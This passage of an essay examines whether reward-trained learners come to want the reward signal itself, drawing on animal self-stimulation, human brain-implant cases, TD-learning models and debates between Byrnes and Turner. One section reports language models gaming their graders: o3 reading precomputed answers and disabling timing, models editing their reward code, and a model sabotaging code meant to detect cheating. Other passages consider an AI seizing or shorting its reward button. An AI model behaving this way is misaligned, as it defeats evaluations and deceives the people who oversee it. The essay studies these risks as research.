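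A preference for the familiar also seems to be only part of the explanation. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers found that 84% of 79 students chose reality in Nozick's original version. When he asked instead about a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine, only about 45% did. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he attributes 12 percentage points of this roughly 40-point drop to removing the advantage of the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions.

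The philosopher Basil Smith objected to De Brigard that leaving a simulation would also mean losing everyone in it. Weijers tested how much relationships matter by asking people about entering a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 people, 42% said that entering would be best for them. In another group of 101, who imagined that their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68% said so. This suggests that much of what people value in reality is particular people. But life outside would also feel lonelier after those people had gone, so someone who cared only about experience might change their answer too.

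The choice De Brigard's students faced is ambiguous in another way. Someone who had spent their whole life in a simulation would have learned to value the friends they met there. Those friends would have stayed the same from every angle, and experience would have corrected mistakes about them. By these tests, the person's values were about the simulated friends, so choosing to stay could mean caring about those friends rather than about the experience of having them.

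## What happens when the reward signal can be obtained directly

An electrode in the right part of the brain can deliver a reward signal without sugar or its taste. This is much closer to supplying the signal alone than an experience machine would be, since the machine would supply the experience of a whole life. Stimulation breaks the link between the reward signal and its usual causes, while outcome devaluation leaves that link intact.

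If value passes back from reward to its predictors, a learner should show little interest in the reward signal before experiencing it, because nothing that leads to the signal has gained value yet. Afterwards, the learner should pursue it strongly, starting with whatever came just before it, such as a lever, a needle or a corner of the room. A planner that scores possible futures by the reward signal would instead want an electrode that triggers the signal as soon as it understood the electrode's effect.

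A rat's initial lack of interest in an electrode proves little, because the rat can't be told what the electrode does. People are more informative, since many know that cocaine produces intense pleasure but have never felt any urge to try it.

### Rats with electrodes

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect in 1954, partly by accident. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds was aiming for the midbrain of his first rat but put the electrode far forward of it. He let the rat settle on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. If he did this when the rat was in a particular corner, it tended to return there. When he started stimulating it somewhere else, it came to prefer the new place.

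In later experiments, rats could stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that when the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and then five times an hour or less. But after a single stimulation through an electrode in one of the best places, a rat sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its path until it happened to step on the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second.

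The simplest TD learner would not search like this. A large positive error should make the rat repeat its last action, but this rat explored the whole box. The stimulation seems to have made it search before it knew where to look. Within a minute or two, though, it had focused its efforts on the pedal.

Olds wondered whether the rats pressed the pedal out of some compulsion brought on by the small box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats started each day having had no stimulation since the day before. Their first run took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. The route had evidently gained value that lasted overnight, as a cached value would.

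The rats also endured pain to get stimulation. To get from one lever to another, they had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats tolerated stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal. HedWeb's *James Olds*, which reprints an earlier article by Olds, describes a hungry rat that stopped where it received stimulation and never went on to the food.

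How much the rats pressed depended heavily on where the electrode was, which popular accounts tend to leave out. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another rat, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session but no more than that when it had the whole day, so it seems to have had enough.

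Bodily needs also affected how often the rats pressed. With a weak current, one rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full. Another, with its electrode in a different place, pressed only when its testosterone was high. At sites where hunger increased pressing, testosterone generally reduced it, and vice versa. Olds inferred that the brain has separate reward systems for different needs, such as food and sex.

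If he was right, the electrode is a less clean test than it first appears, because current at a "food" site might affect the rat's brain much as eating does. A rat pressing for the current could be after the reward signal itself, or it could be after food and getting a close imitation of it.

### Dopamine neurons in mice

An electric current excites every kind of cell near the tip of the wire, whereas optogenetics lets experimenters excite dopamine neurons and little else. Mice will also work for this kind of stimulation. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that untrained mice readily learned to press a lever for the stimulation, without the slowdown that occurs when they press for food. The mice changed how fast they pressed when the number of presses needed for each stimulation changed.

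Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, found a similar adjustment when they varied how much stimulation each press delivered. They also injected nine trained mice with cocaine, which raises dopamine by another route. Without the drug, the mice pressed about 400 times in 45 minutes and received about 85 stimulations. After the highest dose, they pressed about 100 times and received 30.

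This looks similar to outcome devaluation by feeding. A mouse that already has plenty of dopamine presses the lever less, which suggests that it wants something the lever produces rather than the lever itself. The test is weaker than the ones with food because the lever still delivered stimulation, so a caching learner could have learned during the session that each stimulation now added little.

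Other results fit cached value better. A month after their last session, seven mice went back into the chamber, where pressing the lever now turned on only the flashing light that used to accompany stimulation. They pressed it a lot, whereas control mice did not. Because this was the same lever as before, they may have been working for the light, expecting the laser, or pressing out of habit. However, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found that mice soon pressed less once pressing no longer produced stimulation.

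### Which mice put up with shocks

Pascoli and colleagues then ran four sessions in which every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock, signaled by a warning cue. They counted a mouse as persisting if it gave up less than 20% of its usual stimulations, and as stopping if it gave up more than 80%. They did the same with mice that pressed for cocaine or sugar.

| What the mice pressed for | Number of mice | Persisted | Stopped | In between |
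|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The zero for sugar is weak evidence because the experimenters had chosen a shock just strong enough to stop mice pressing for sugar, and those mice had as much ordinary food as they wanted. The difference between stimulation and cocaine is harder to attribute to the experiment's design, though the laser also acts faster than any drug.

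Almost a third of the mice gave up direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons to avoid a mild shock. They had earned as many stimulations in training as the mice that persisted, and when each stimulation required more and more lever presses, the two groups stopped at about the same point. So the lever was probably worth about as much to both. But by the end of training, before any shocks, the mice that later persisted made more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it. Pascoli and colleagues take this as a sign of impulsiveness. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* also reports that some mice persist and others stop.

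Persistence also depended on the orbitofrontal cortex. When Pascoli and colleagues suppressed it with a drug, 5 of 16 mice (31%) persisted, compared with 14 of the same 16 in a later round without the drug. The mice had more experience with the lever by the later round, which may explain part of the difference, but 31% is also well below the 68% that persisted in the first group. If the orbitofrontal cortex represents states or outcomes, the persistent mice were probably not just repeating a habit.

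### What people sought and what they felt

People can describe what direct stimulation feels like. Portenoy and colleagues published the best-described case in 1986, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their account. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. Soon after the operation she noticed that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She eventually used it all day, neglected washing and looking after her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm.

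Nothing suggests that she wanted the stimulation before she had felt it. Once she had, she turned the dial and often tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger, which takes some understanding of what the device does. A cached value for the dial would have kept her turning it but wouldn't have led her to tamper with the device, so she was planning how to get more stimulation.

At times she also begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. In later years, her use was accompanied by anxiety attacks and almost complete inactivity. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) concludes that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case can show that this happens but not how often, and most people with such implants have them in places chosen for other effects.

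Older cases come from the psychiatrist Robert Heath. A young man known as B-19 could press a button to stimulate his septal region, an area towards the front of the brain. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he did so 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 times in another, and protested whenever the experimenters took the device away.

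Accounts of what he felt differ. The BBC's *The science of addiction* says he expressed no delight, which would make him a good example of "wanting" without "liking". But Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say that he reported pleasure and euphoria and showed both in his behaviour. Their account deserves more weight on this point because they were there, but they also had an interest in the result, since they were using the stimulation in a now notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation.

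People who could stimulate their own brains by pressing a button didn't always do it for pleasure. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, HedWeb's reprint of writing by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who preferred one button because it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached it, and often felt impatient and anxious. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's report on two patients, also concludes that people will stimulate some places in the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

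These people sought the effects of the stimulation, and most of them liked at least some of those effects, so it is hard to say whether any of them wanted the reward signal itself. The woman with the thalamic electrode may have wanted the sensations, the way other people want food or sex, while the signal reinforced her behavior without her noticing it.

Someone can want a brain event as such only if they can represent it. Animals have some ability to do this. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use stimulation of their own brains as a cue for where to go, even when the stimulation was in areas they wouldn't work to have stimulated. But detecting an artificial disturbance is very different from noticing the signal that sugar normally sets off.

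### An error that learning can't cancel

Ordinary rewards stop producing prediction errors once the learner expects them. A. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs never do. If dopamine carries the TD error, and cocaine raises dopamine whatever the animal was expecting, then every dose should register as better than expected. He added a term D for the drug's direct effect:

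δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The "max" means that the error is whichever of the two quantities is larger, so it can never fall below D.

Suppose pressing a lever delivers a dose with an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.5, and the trial then ends. Let α be 0.5 and let the lever start with a value of 0.

On the first dose, the error is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the lever's value rises by half of that, to 0.75. On the second, the error is 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.75, and the value rises to 1.125, which is more than the ordinary reward the lever delivers. On the third, the same sum is 0.375, which is less than D, so the error is D instead. From then on the error is 0.5, and each dose adds 0.25 to the lever's value.

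| Doses | Value of a lever that delivers food worth 1 | Value of a lever that delivers the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.625 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 5.625 |

The floor, not the extra dopamine, causes the runaway growth. Without the floor, the error would be 1 − V + 0.5, and the lever's value would settle at 1.5, which is too high but stable.

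A value that grows without limit would explain why some users put up with ever worse consequences, since it must eventually outweigh any fixed harm. By itself, it doesn't explain why Pascoli's mice split into two groups after the same amount of stimulation.

The model also makes the risky prediction that blocking should not occur with cocaine. Cocaine should always produce an error of at least D, so a light added to a tone should gain value no matter how well the tone already predicts the drug.

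Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007 and found blocking. A cue that already predicted cocaine kept an added cue from gaining value, much as a cue for food would. They concluded that cocaine does not keep producing a signal of larger-than-expected reward indefinitely.

That is strong evidence against a floor on the error, at least for cocaine under the conditions tested, but not against the milder idea that drugs inflate the error. In the version that settles at 1.5, the error reaches zero, so blocking should occur as usual.

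Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons and found that a burst of dopamine at the right moment can overcome blocking. Cocaine may fail to do this because it raises dopamine slowly and over a longer period, rather than in a burst tied to one event. Redish's equation may therefore describe the effects of stimulation by electrode or laser better than those of the drugs he wrote it for.

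### Language models that can reach their own grader

Unlike a rat pressing a lever for reward, a language model can read a description of how its reward is produced. Developers train many such models using the score from a *grader* as the reward signal. A grader is a program that scores each answer, for example by running tests on the model's code. If the model can read or change the grader, it can get a high score without doing the task.

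A model might exploit a faulty test, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. This requires only a habit of making tests pass. If a model instead overwrites the number that records its reward, that suggests the model's goal is the reward itself.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes the early experiment closest to the second case. Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist, and then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. Even after this training, the model edited the code to raise its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the training in cheating never did so in 100,000 trials.

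Exploiting faulty tests was far more common. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a larger set of software tasks. They suspected that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because o3 could see how those were scored. In one attempt, when asked to make a program faster, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the grader had already computed, submitted it, and disabled the timing.

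The scores in this evaluation were not used to train o3, so cheating brought it no reward signal. The model may have mistaken the evaluation for training, but a simpler explanation is that high scores had come with reward in the past, and o3 had learned to produce them. In that case, the score is to o3 roughly what the light is to the rat. Researchers could test between these explanations by convincing a model that a score no longer affects its reward, then checking whether it still cheats to raise the score.

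In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) come closer to testing whether knowledge alone is enough. They first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with the exit code that signals success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. Cheating became the model's usual method only after it had tried the tricks and been rewarded for them.

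The model learned more than how to pass tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The same tricks had earned the same reward in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what the model came to pursue.

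## The argument that value transfer turns learners towards the world

Rats, mice and people eagerly pursued direct brain stimulation once they had felt it, but there is no evidence that any of them sought it beforehand. Byrnes and Turner have each argued that we should expect this of learners trained by reward, because learning makes them want the things that regularly led to the reward signal but gives them no comparable desire for the signal itself.

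Their argument can be set out in five premises.

1. When reward exceeds expectation, the learner credits whatever it was perceiving, thinking or doing just before.
2. The learner represents those things as features of the world, such as sugar, a lever or a friend.
3. The signal itself gets little credit, because the learner doesn't represent it, because it comes too late, or because its causes already predict it.
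4. The learner judges a plan by the values it has now, not by forecasting how much reward signal the plan would bring.
5. Learning how the signal works changes what the learner believes, but doesn't by itself make the signal valuable.

If all five hold, a learner that has never obtained the signal directly will pursue things in the world, even if it knows exactly how to get the signal.

Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives most of the reasons for the third premise. He calls blocking "finders keepers" because the first idea that predicts a reward keeps the credit for it. He adds that when the brain assigns credit, it may favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas such as "certain neural signals in my brain".

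Turner's version, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doesn't depend on blocking. He mainly discusses learners that adjust their policy directly, and he suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest pleasure. When someone enjoys a slice of pizza, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and the person would have come to care slightly more about reward. Turner sees no reason for a learner to start out thinking about reward. A robot that puts away trash in a blue room might just as well think about making the wall blue.

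Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. People don't clearly fall outside this definition, since he thinks most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they needed the food. He concludes that people care about their experiences, but only weakly. Pleasure may also differ from the reward signal, so the choice doesn't settle whether people want the signal.

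### Where the credit goes

If the first premise is right, small changes in what a learner can perceive should change what it comes to want. Byrnes (2025) describes such a case in *Reward button alignment*. A person rewards an AI by pressing a button. If the AI watches the person on video, it sees a conspicuous button press just before each reward, and after a few presses it wants more of them. If the person instead hides the button, pauses the AI while reading an email it has sent, and delivers the same reward signal before restarting it, the AI perceives the reward as following directly from sending the email, and comes to want to do that.

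*Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* provides some related evidence. Rats poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and some also received a sensory cue with the stimulation. Further pokes during the one second of stimulation had no effect, but the rats with the cue made many more of them than the rats without it. Rats that got stimulation alone made only slightly more than control rats, and that difference was not quite statistically significant. The dopamine signal seems to drive behaviour much more strongly when it comes with something the animal can perceive. The cue may also have helped simply by showing the rats that a poke had worked.

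The experiments of Sharpe and colleagues are less favourable to the premise, because rats did not learn to work for cues that came before bursts of dopamine. But the results count more against the idea that dopamine assigns credit than against the premise, since rats do work for cues that came before sugar, however the brain assigns the credit.

The claim that learners don't represent the signal is harder to defend in general. Mice can learn to use stimulation of their own brains as a cue, and Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, concluded that how animals represent stimulation of their dopamine neurons depends on its frequency. Language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument because thoughts about reward can therefore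 be present when that training starts, and the training can then strengthen them.

The reward signal itself is less likely to gain value as a predictor, because it arrives at the same time as the prediction error rather than before it. But whatever comes just before the signal can still gain value. In a machine this might be a current in a wire, which is closer to the reward than anything the designers meant the machine to value.

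### The button and the wire

Byrnes defended the argument in an online exchange with a critic who thought it too fragile. He imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a button on the wall. He expected the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize control of it if it could. Shorting the wire that runs from the button behind the wall would bring the same reward, but he thought the agent need not want to break open the wall and do this.

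The critic asked whether the agent would still ignore the wire if it had known about wires during training, and whether the order of learning mattered. Byrnes replied that the agent could understand the button perfectly well. It might even keep similar buttons in a basement drawer and attach them to wires for its own projects.

The critic still objected that designers could hardly count on an agent being just intelligent enough to stop at the button. An unintelligent agent would value videos of the button being pressed, and a more intelligent one would value real presses. One slightly more intelligent still would turn to what lies closer to the signal, first the wire and then its own reward circuit.

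Byrnes answered that the agent's desires change through its experience of reward, not through intelligence. The agent loses interest in videos because no reward follows them, but it has no similar disappointment with the button. If it ever shorted the wire, the reward would make it want to do so again, as a first dose can hook someone on a drug. Until then, it judges the idea by what it already wants, and by that standard shorting the wire would destroy the best thing in the world and make the agent stop caring about the button.

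Blocking depends on the order of learning, so the critic's question about order needs a fuller answer. Suppose the agent registers the feature *press* when it sees the button go down and the feature *current* when it detects current in the wire. It learns their values by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with α at 0.5. Shorting the wire produces current without a press, so before the agent has ever tried this, the value it expects from it is the value of *current*.

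- **The agent learns about the button first.** *Press* is already worth 1 when the agent starts to detect the current. On the next press the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so *current* gains nothing, and shorting the wire is worth 0.
- **The agent notices both from the start.** The first press gives an error of 1, and each feature rises to 0.5. The prediction is now correct, so learning stops. Shorting the wire is worth 0.5.
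- **The agent notices the current partway through.** If *press* has reached 0.8, the two features share the remaining 0.2 equally, and shorting the wire is worth 0.1.

Blocking therefore protects the button fully only if the agent has finished learning about the button before it starts to register the current. Byrnes's agent with the drawer of buttons might still be safe, because credit goes only to what the agent has in mind when a reward arrives, and an agent can know that buttons have wires without thinking of the current each time.

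Even complete blocking can end if the wire becomes unreliable. Suppose *press* is worth 1 and *current* 0, and the wire is then cut before every other press and repaired before the next. On the first press with the wire cut, the agent sees the press but detects no current and gets no reward, so the error is −1 and *press* falls to 0.5. After the repair, the two features together predict 0.5 and the reward is 1, so each gains 0.25.

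| Times the wire has been cut and repaired | Value of *press* | Value of *current* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

After ten repairs, the agent assigns almost no value to the press of a disconnected button. It would short the wire if that were easier than getting someone to press the button, although it has never shorted a wire before. A press with the wire intact is still worth 1, the sum of the two values, so ease is the agent's only reason to prefer shorting the wire.

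The result depends on how the agent represents the fault. Suppose that instead of *current*, it registers *break* when it sees that the wire is broken. Learning then stops only when *press* is worth 1 and *press* plus *break* is worth 0, so *break* settles at −1 and the button regains its full value. The presses and rewards are the same as before, but the agent now treats a cut wire as something wrong with the button, and shorting the wire has no value.

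These results also assume that the agent sees the press while the current is flowing. If it treats the current as a separate state that follows the press, the TD rule works as it did for the light and the tone. With γ at 0.9, *current* ends up worth 1 and *press* 0.9, even if nobody ever cuts the wire. So Byrnes is right that greater intelligence doesn't by itself move value from the button to the wire, but the arrangement is delicate, as the critic says, because it depends on what the agent notices, when it notices it and how reliable the wire is.

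### Judging plans by present values

A value is itself a forecast of reward, so present values and forecasts of reward are not sharply different. The difference is whether the learner uses a cached estimate or reasons from what it knows about what produces the reward signal. The two can disagree. For example, some people know what cocaine does but feel no urge to try it.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) attributes this to two separate kinds of learning. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes someone's beliefs but not their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. A new belief can still change a decision, because it changes what the person expects a plan to lead to. The fifth premise is only that learning the fact "this wire carries my reward signal" doesn't make the learner want the signal.

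The rats in *Preconditioned cues have no value* support the separation, because they expected sugar when they heard the noise but would not work to hear it. Balleine's rats also fit the fourth premise, because when they were full they kept pressing for food until they had tasted it in that state.

The behaviour of rats that lacked sodium is harder to reconcile with the argument. They approached the salt lever at once, though every experience they'd had of it was bad. This doesn't directly contradict the fifth premise, because the rats' bodily needs had changed while their knowledge had not. But it shows that a learner can find something attractive without first being rewarded for it, at least where evolution has predisposed it to.

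A learner that updates its cached values from simulated events, as the DYNA design does, could also come to value the signal through imagination. If the agent imagines shorting the wire and its model predicts a reward of 1, then with α at 0.5 the plan's value is 0.5 after one rehearsal and about 0.94 after four. The fifth premise therefore requires that imagined rewards count for little or nothing in learning. People don't become addicted to cocaine by reading about it, which suggests that their imagined rewards count for little, but an engineer could build a learner in which imagined rewards count fully.

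A learner that understands its own training may have a further reason to leave its reward signal alone. Turner imagines an AI that has learned to put away trash and now considers pressing its own reward button. It foresees that pressing the button would make it want to press again and stop putting away trash. Since it wants the trash put away, it doesn't press. Turner thinks this is why people usually avoid such things, and Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. A rat presumably can't reason like this, so its lack of interest in an electrode it has never tried must have a simpler cause.

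### Learners that do aim at reward

The fourth premise does not hold for some learners because of how they are designed. The robot that scored possible futures by the signal it would receive pulled the lever as soon as it could predict what the lever did. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical planner that maximizes reward, would also seize control of its reward, but he thinks AIXI has little relevance to the systems people train.

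Gwern, who disputed Turner's conclusion, argues that a training method that does not itself pursue reward can produce an agent that does. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left. If the experimenters stop training it and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left forever. Now suppose the network has a memory and sees the reward after each choice, and the rewarded lever switches from time to time during training. This network learns how to learn from the rewards it sees. If the reward moves after training stops, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other one, without any change to its connections.

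The second network clearly represents reward, because reward is one of its inputs, so it does not meet the third premise's requirement that the signal be hidden from the learner. It is less clear that the network wants reward in Turner's sense. It uses reward as evidence of which lever to choose, and in the example it can get reward only by choosing a lever. If someone falsified its input, it would follow the false reports, but that would not by itself show that it wants reward, since a person can follow a false map without wanting the map.

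Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change what a model believes about its reward without rewarding it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

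Their measure is the difference between the two copies' rates. If the first copy used the compact style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. A model that took the documents only as a hint about good style would have no reason to favour the grader's preference over the user's. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In a test where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise, the honesty of a late version depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded than the honesty of an early version did.

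This limits the fifth premise. The late versions changed their behavior in response to facts about the grader, without any reward for acting on those facts. The simplest explanation is that "the grader will approve of this" had become a valuable feature in its own right. A new belief about what the grader approves of then immediately changes the value of a plan, just as seeing a screen's edge lowered the robot's value for a video. Learning a fact can therefore redirect a desire that reward has already created, though it doesn't create the desire.

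The grader's approval, however, is an event just before the reward signal, like the press of the button, and the versions that followed that approval were not tampering with their reward. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Their result supports the critic's prediction that value can move a step closer to the signal, but not that it will reach the signal itself.

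Turner disputes the common argument that training, by selecting agents that get high reward, selects agents that want it. He argues that training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

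His reply is weaker when training includes many different tasks. The goal may be red in one maze, but elsewhere it will be a correct proof or a working program, and only reward and things closely tied to it accompany success in every task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, models this with simple mathematics. In the model, an agent can solve each task either with a method specific to that task or by working out what earns reward. The more varied the tasks, the more likely the agent was to end up reasoning about reward, even if it rarely did so at first. This result depends mostly on two assumptions, that such reasoning gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific methods do. The post proposes experiments to check them. Turner himself had noted that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any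 one task.

An agent might also stumble on the signal by accident. Some reinforcement-learning methods provably find the policy that earns the most reward eventually, but the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner points out that such an agent would have to cross the world to try cocaine, if cocaine were rewarding enough, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

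But an agent can find one wire without trying everything. Suppose it acts at random on one step in 100, and one random action in 100 shorts the wire. It then has about a 63% chance of shorting the wire at least once in 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step a second. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. Byrnes likewise thinks that continued learning tends to bring an agent's desires closer to whatever its reward function actually rewards. So the argument describes what a learner wants at first, and those desires last only if something keeps the learner from discovering the reward signal.

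Even a learner that never discovers its reward signal may pursue the wrong things in the world. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes imagines a powerful AI whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The AI might force the user to exercise on pain of death, and its lack of interest in the reward signal would not make it any safer.

### Other explanations

Perhaps animals pursue things in the world because those things trigger their primary rewards. In that case, value has to pass back only one step for a rat to want sugar. This explains the salt experiment better than value transfer does, since the brain seems to have an inborn way of judging salt. But inborn triggers respond to salt and lithium chloride alike, and people care about many things that no inborn trigger could detect, such as the welfare of strangers they will never meet.

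Byrnes explains this kind of concern by combining inborn triggers with learning. He suggests that the brain has crude inborn detectors for faces, voices and human touch, which train a richer model of what people are like while a person is present. When nobody is present, the training stops, but the model still responds to thoughts about people, so the idea of someone suffering is unpleasant. He says he would refuse to vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. If the learning rate is zero when nobody is present, concern for distant people would not fade for lack of reward. Allport's sailor would need a similar mechanism to keep loving the sea. The proposal is speculative, but it shows how a learner could keep some values while correcting others.

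The critic in the button exchange thinks people's concern for reality comes from evolution and from what they copy from their culture. He points out that people can cope with dangers that kill on the first mistake, which nobody could learn to avoid by being punished for mistakes. Byrnes replies that evolution achieves much of this through reward. Falls often kill, so people evolved a fear of heights, and that fear teaches each person to avoid cliffs in flexible ways. Both agree that evolution matters, but they disagree about a learner without such an inheritance. The critic expects it to drift towards its reward signal as it becomes more intelligent, while Byrnes expects it to want whatever came before the signal.

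De Font-Reaulx treats the reward signal only as evidence about basic value, so he questions whether it was ever what a learner wants. Ordinary TD learning will still arrive at the correct estimates if the signal is right on average, but not if it is consistently wrong. Suppose healthy eating is what has basic value, and a cake worth 0.2 by that standard produces a signal of 1. TD learning will settle on an estimate of 1 however much cake the person eats, and only reasoning can correct it.

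The view differs most from value transfer in how it treats a signal that the learner knows to be artificial. Suppose someone gives a new activity a 10% chance of having high basic value, then receives a strong signal. Such signals follow 90% of activities with high value and 10% of others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the activity has high value rises to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 50%. But if the person knows that an electrode produced the signal, the estimate stays at 10%, because the signal would have come whether or not the activity had high value. De Font-Reaulx compares the artificial signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know the cause, and concludes that a rational agent would not manufacture misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

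| Explanation | What a machine rewarded through the button and wire will want | What happens when someone who already enjoys brain stimulation learns how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Value transfer | Presses of the button, until it has tried the wire or learned to credit the current | They want it as much as before |
| Inborn triggers | Whatever triggers the signal, which includes current from a shorted wire | They want it as much as before, if it triggers the same brain systems as natural rewards |
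| Evolution | The signal, once it is clever enough | No clear prediction |
| The signal as evidence | Presses of the button, if it can recognise a false signal and had reason to value presses | They want it less |

The woman with the thalamic electrode is a difficult case for the evidence view. She knew what the device did and still turned the dial all day, as value transfer predicts. But she also begged other people to limit her access to it, as if she had discounted the signal on reflection while it continued to affect her behaviour. De Font-Reaulx could say that she was not fully rational, but that would be a claim about how people ought to treat the signal. He would still need TD learning, or something like it, to explain what she did.
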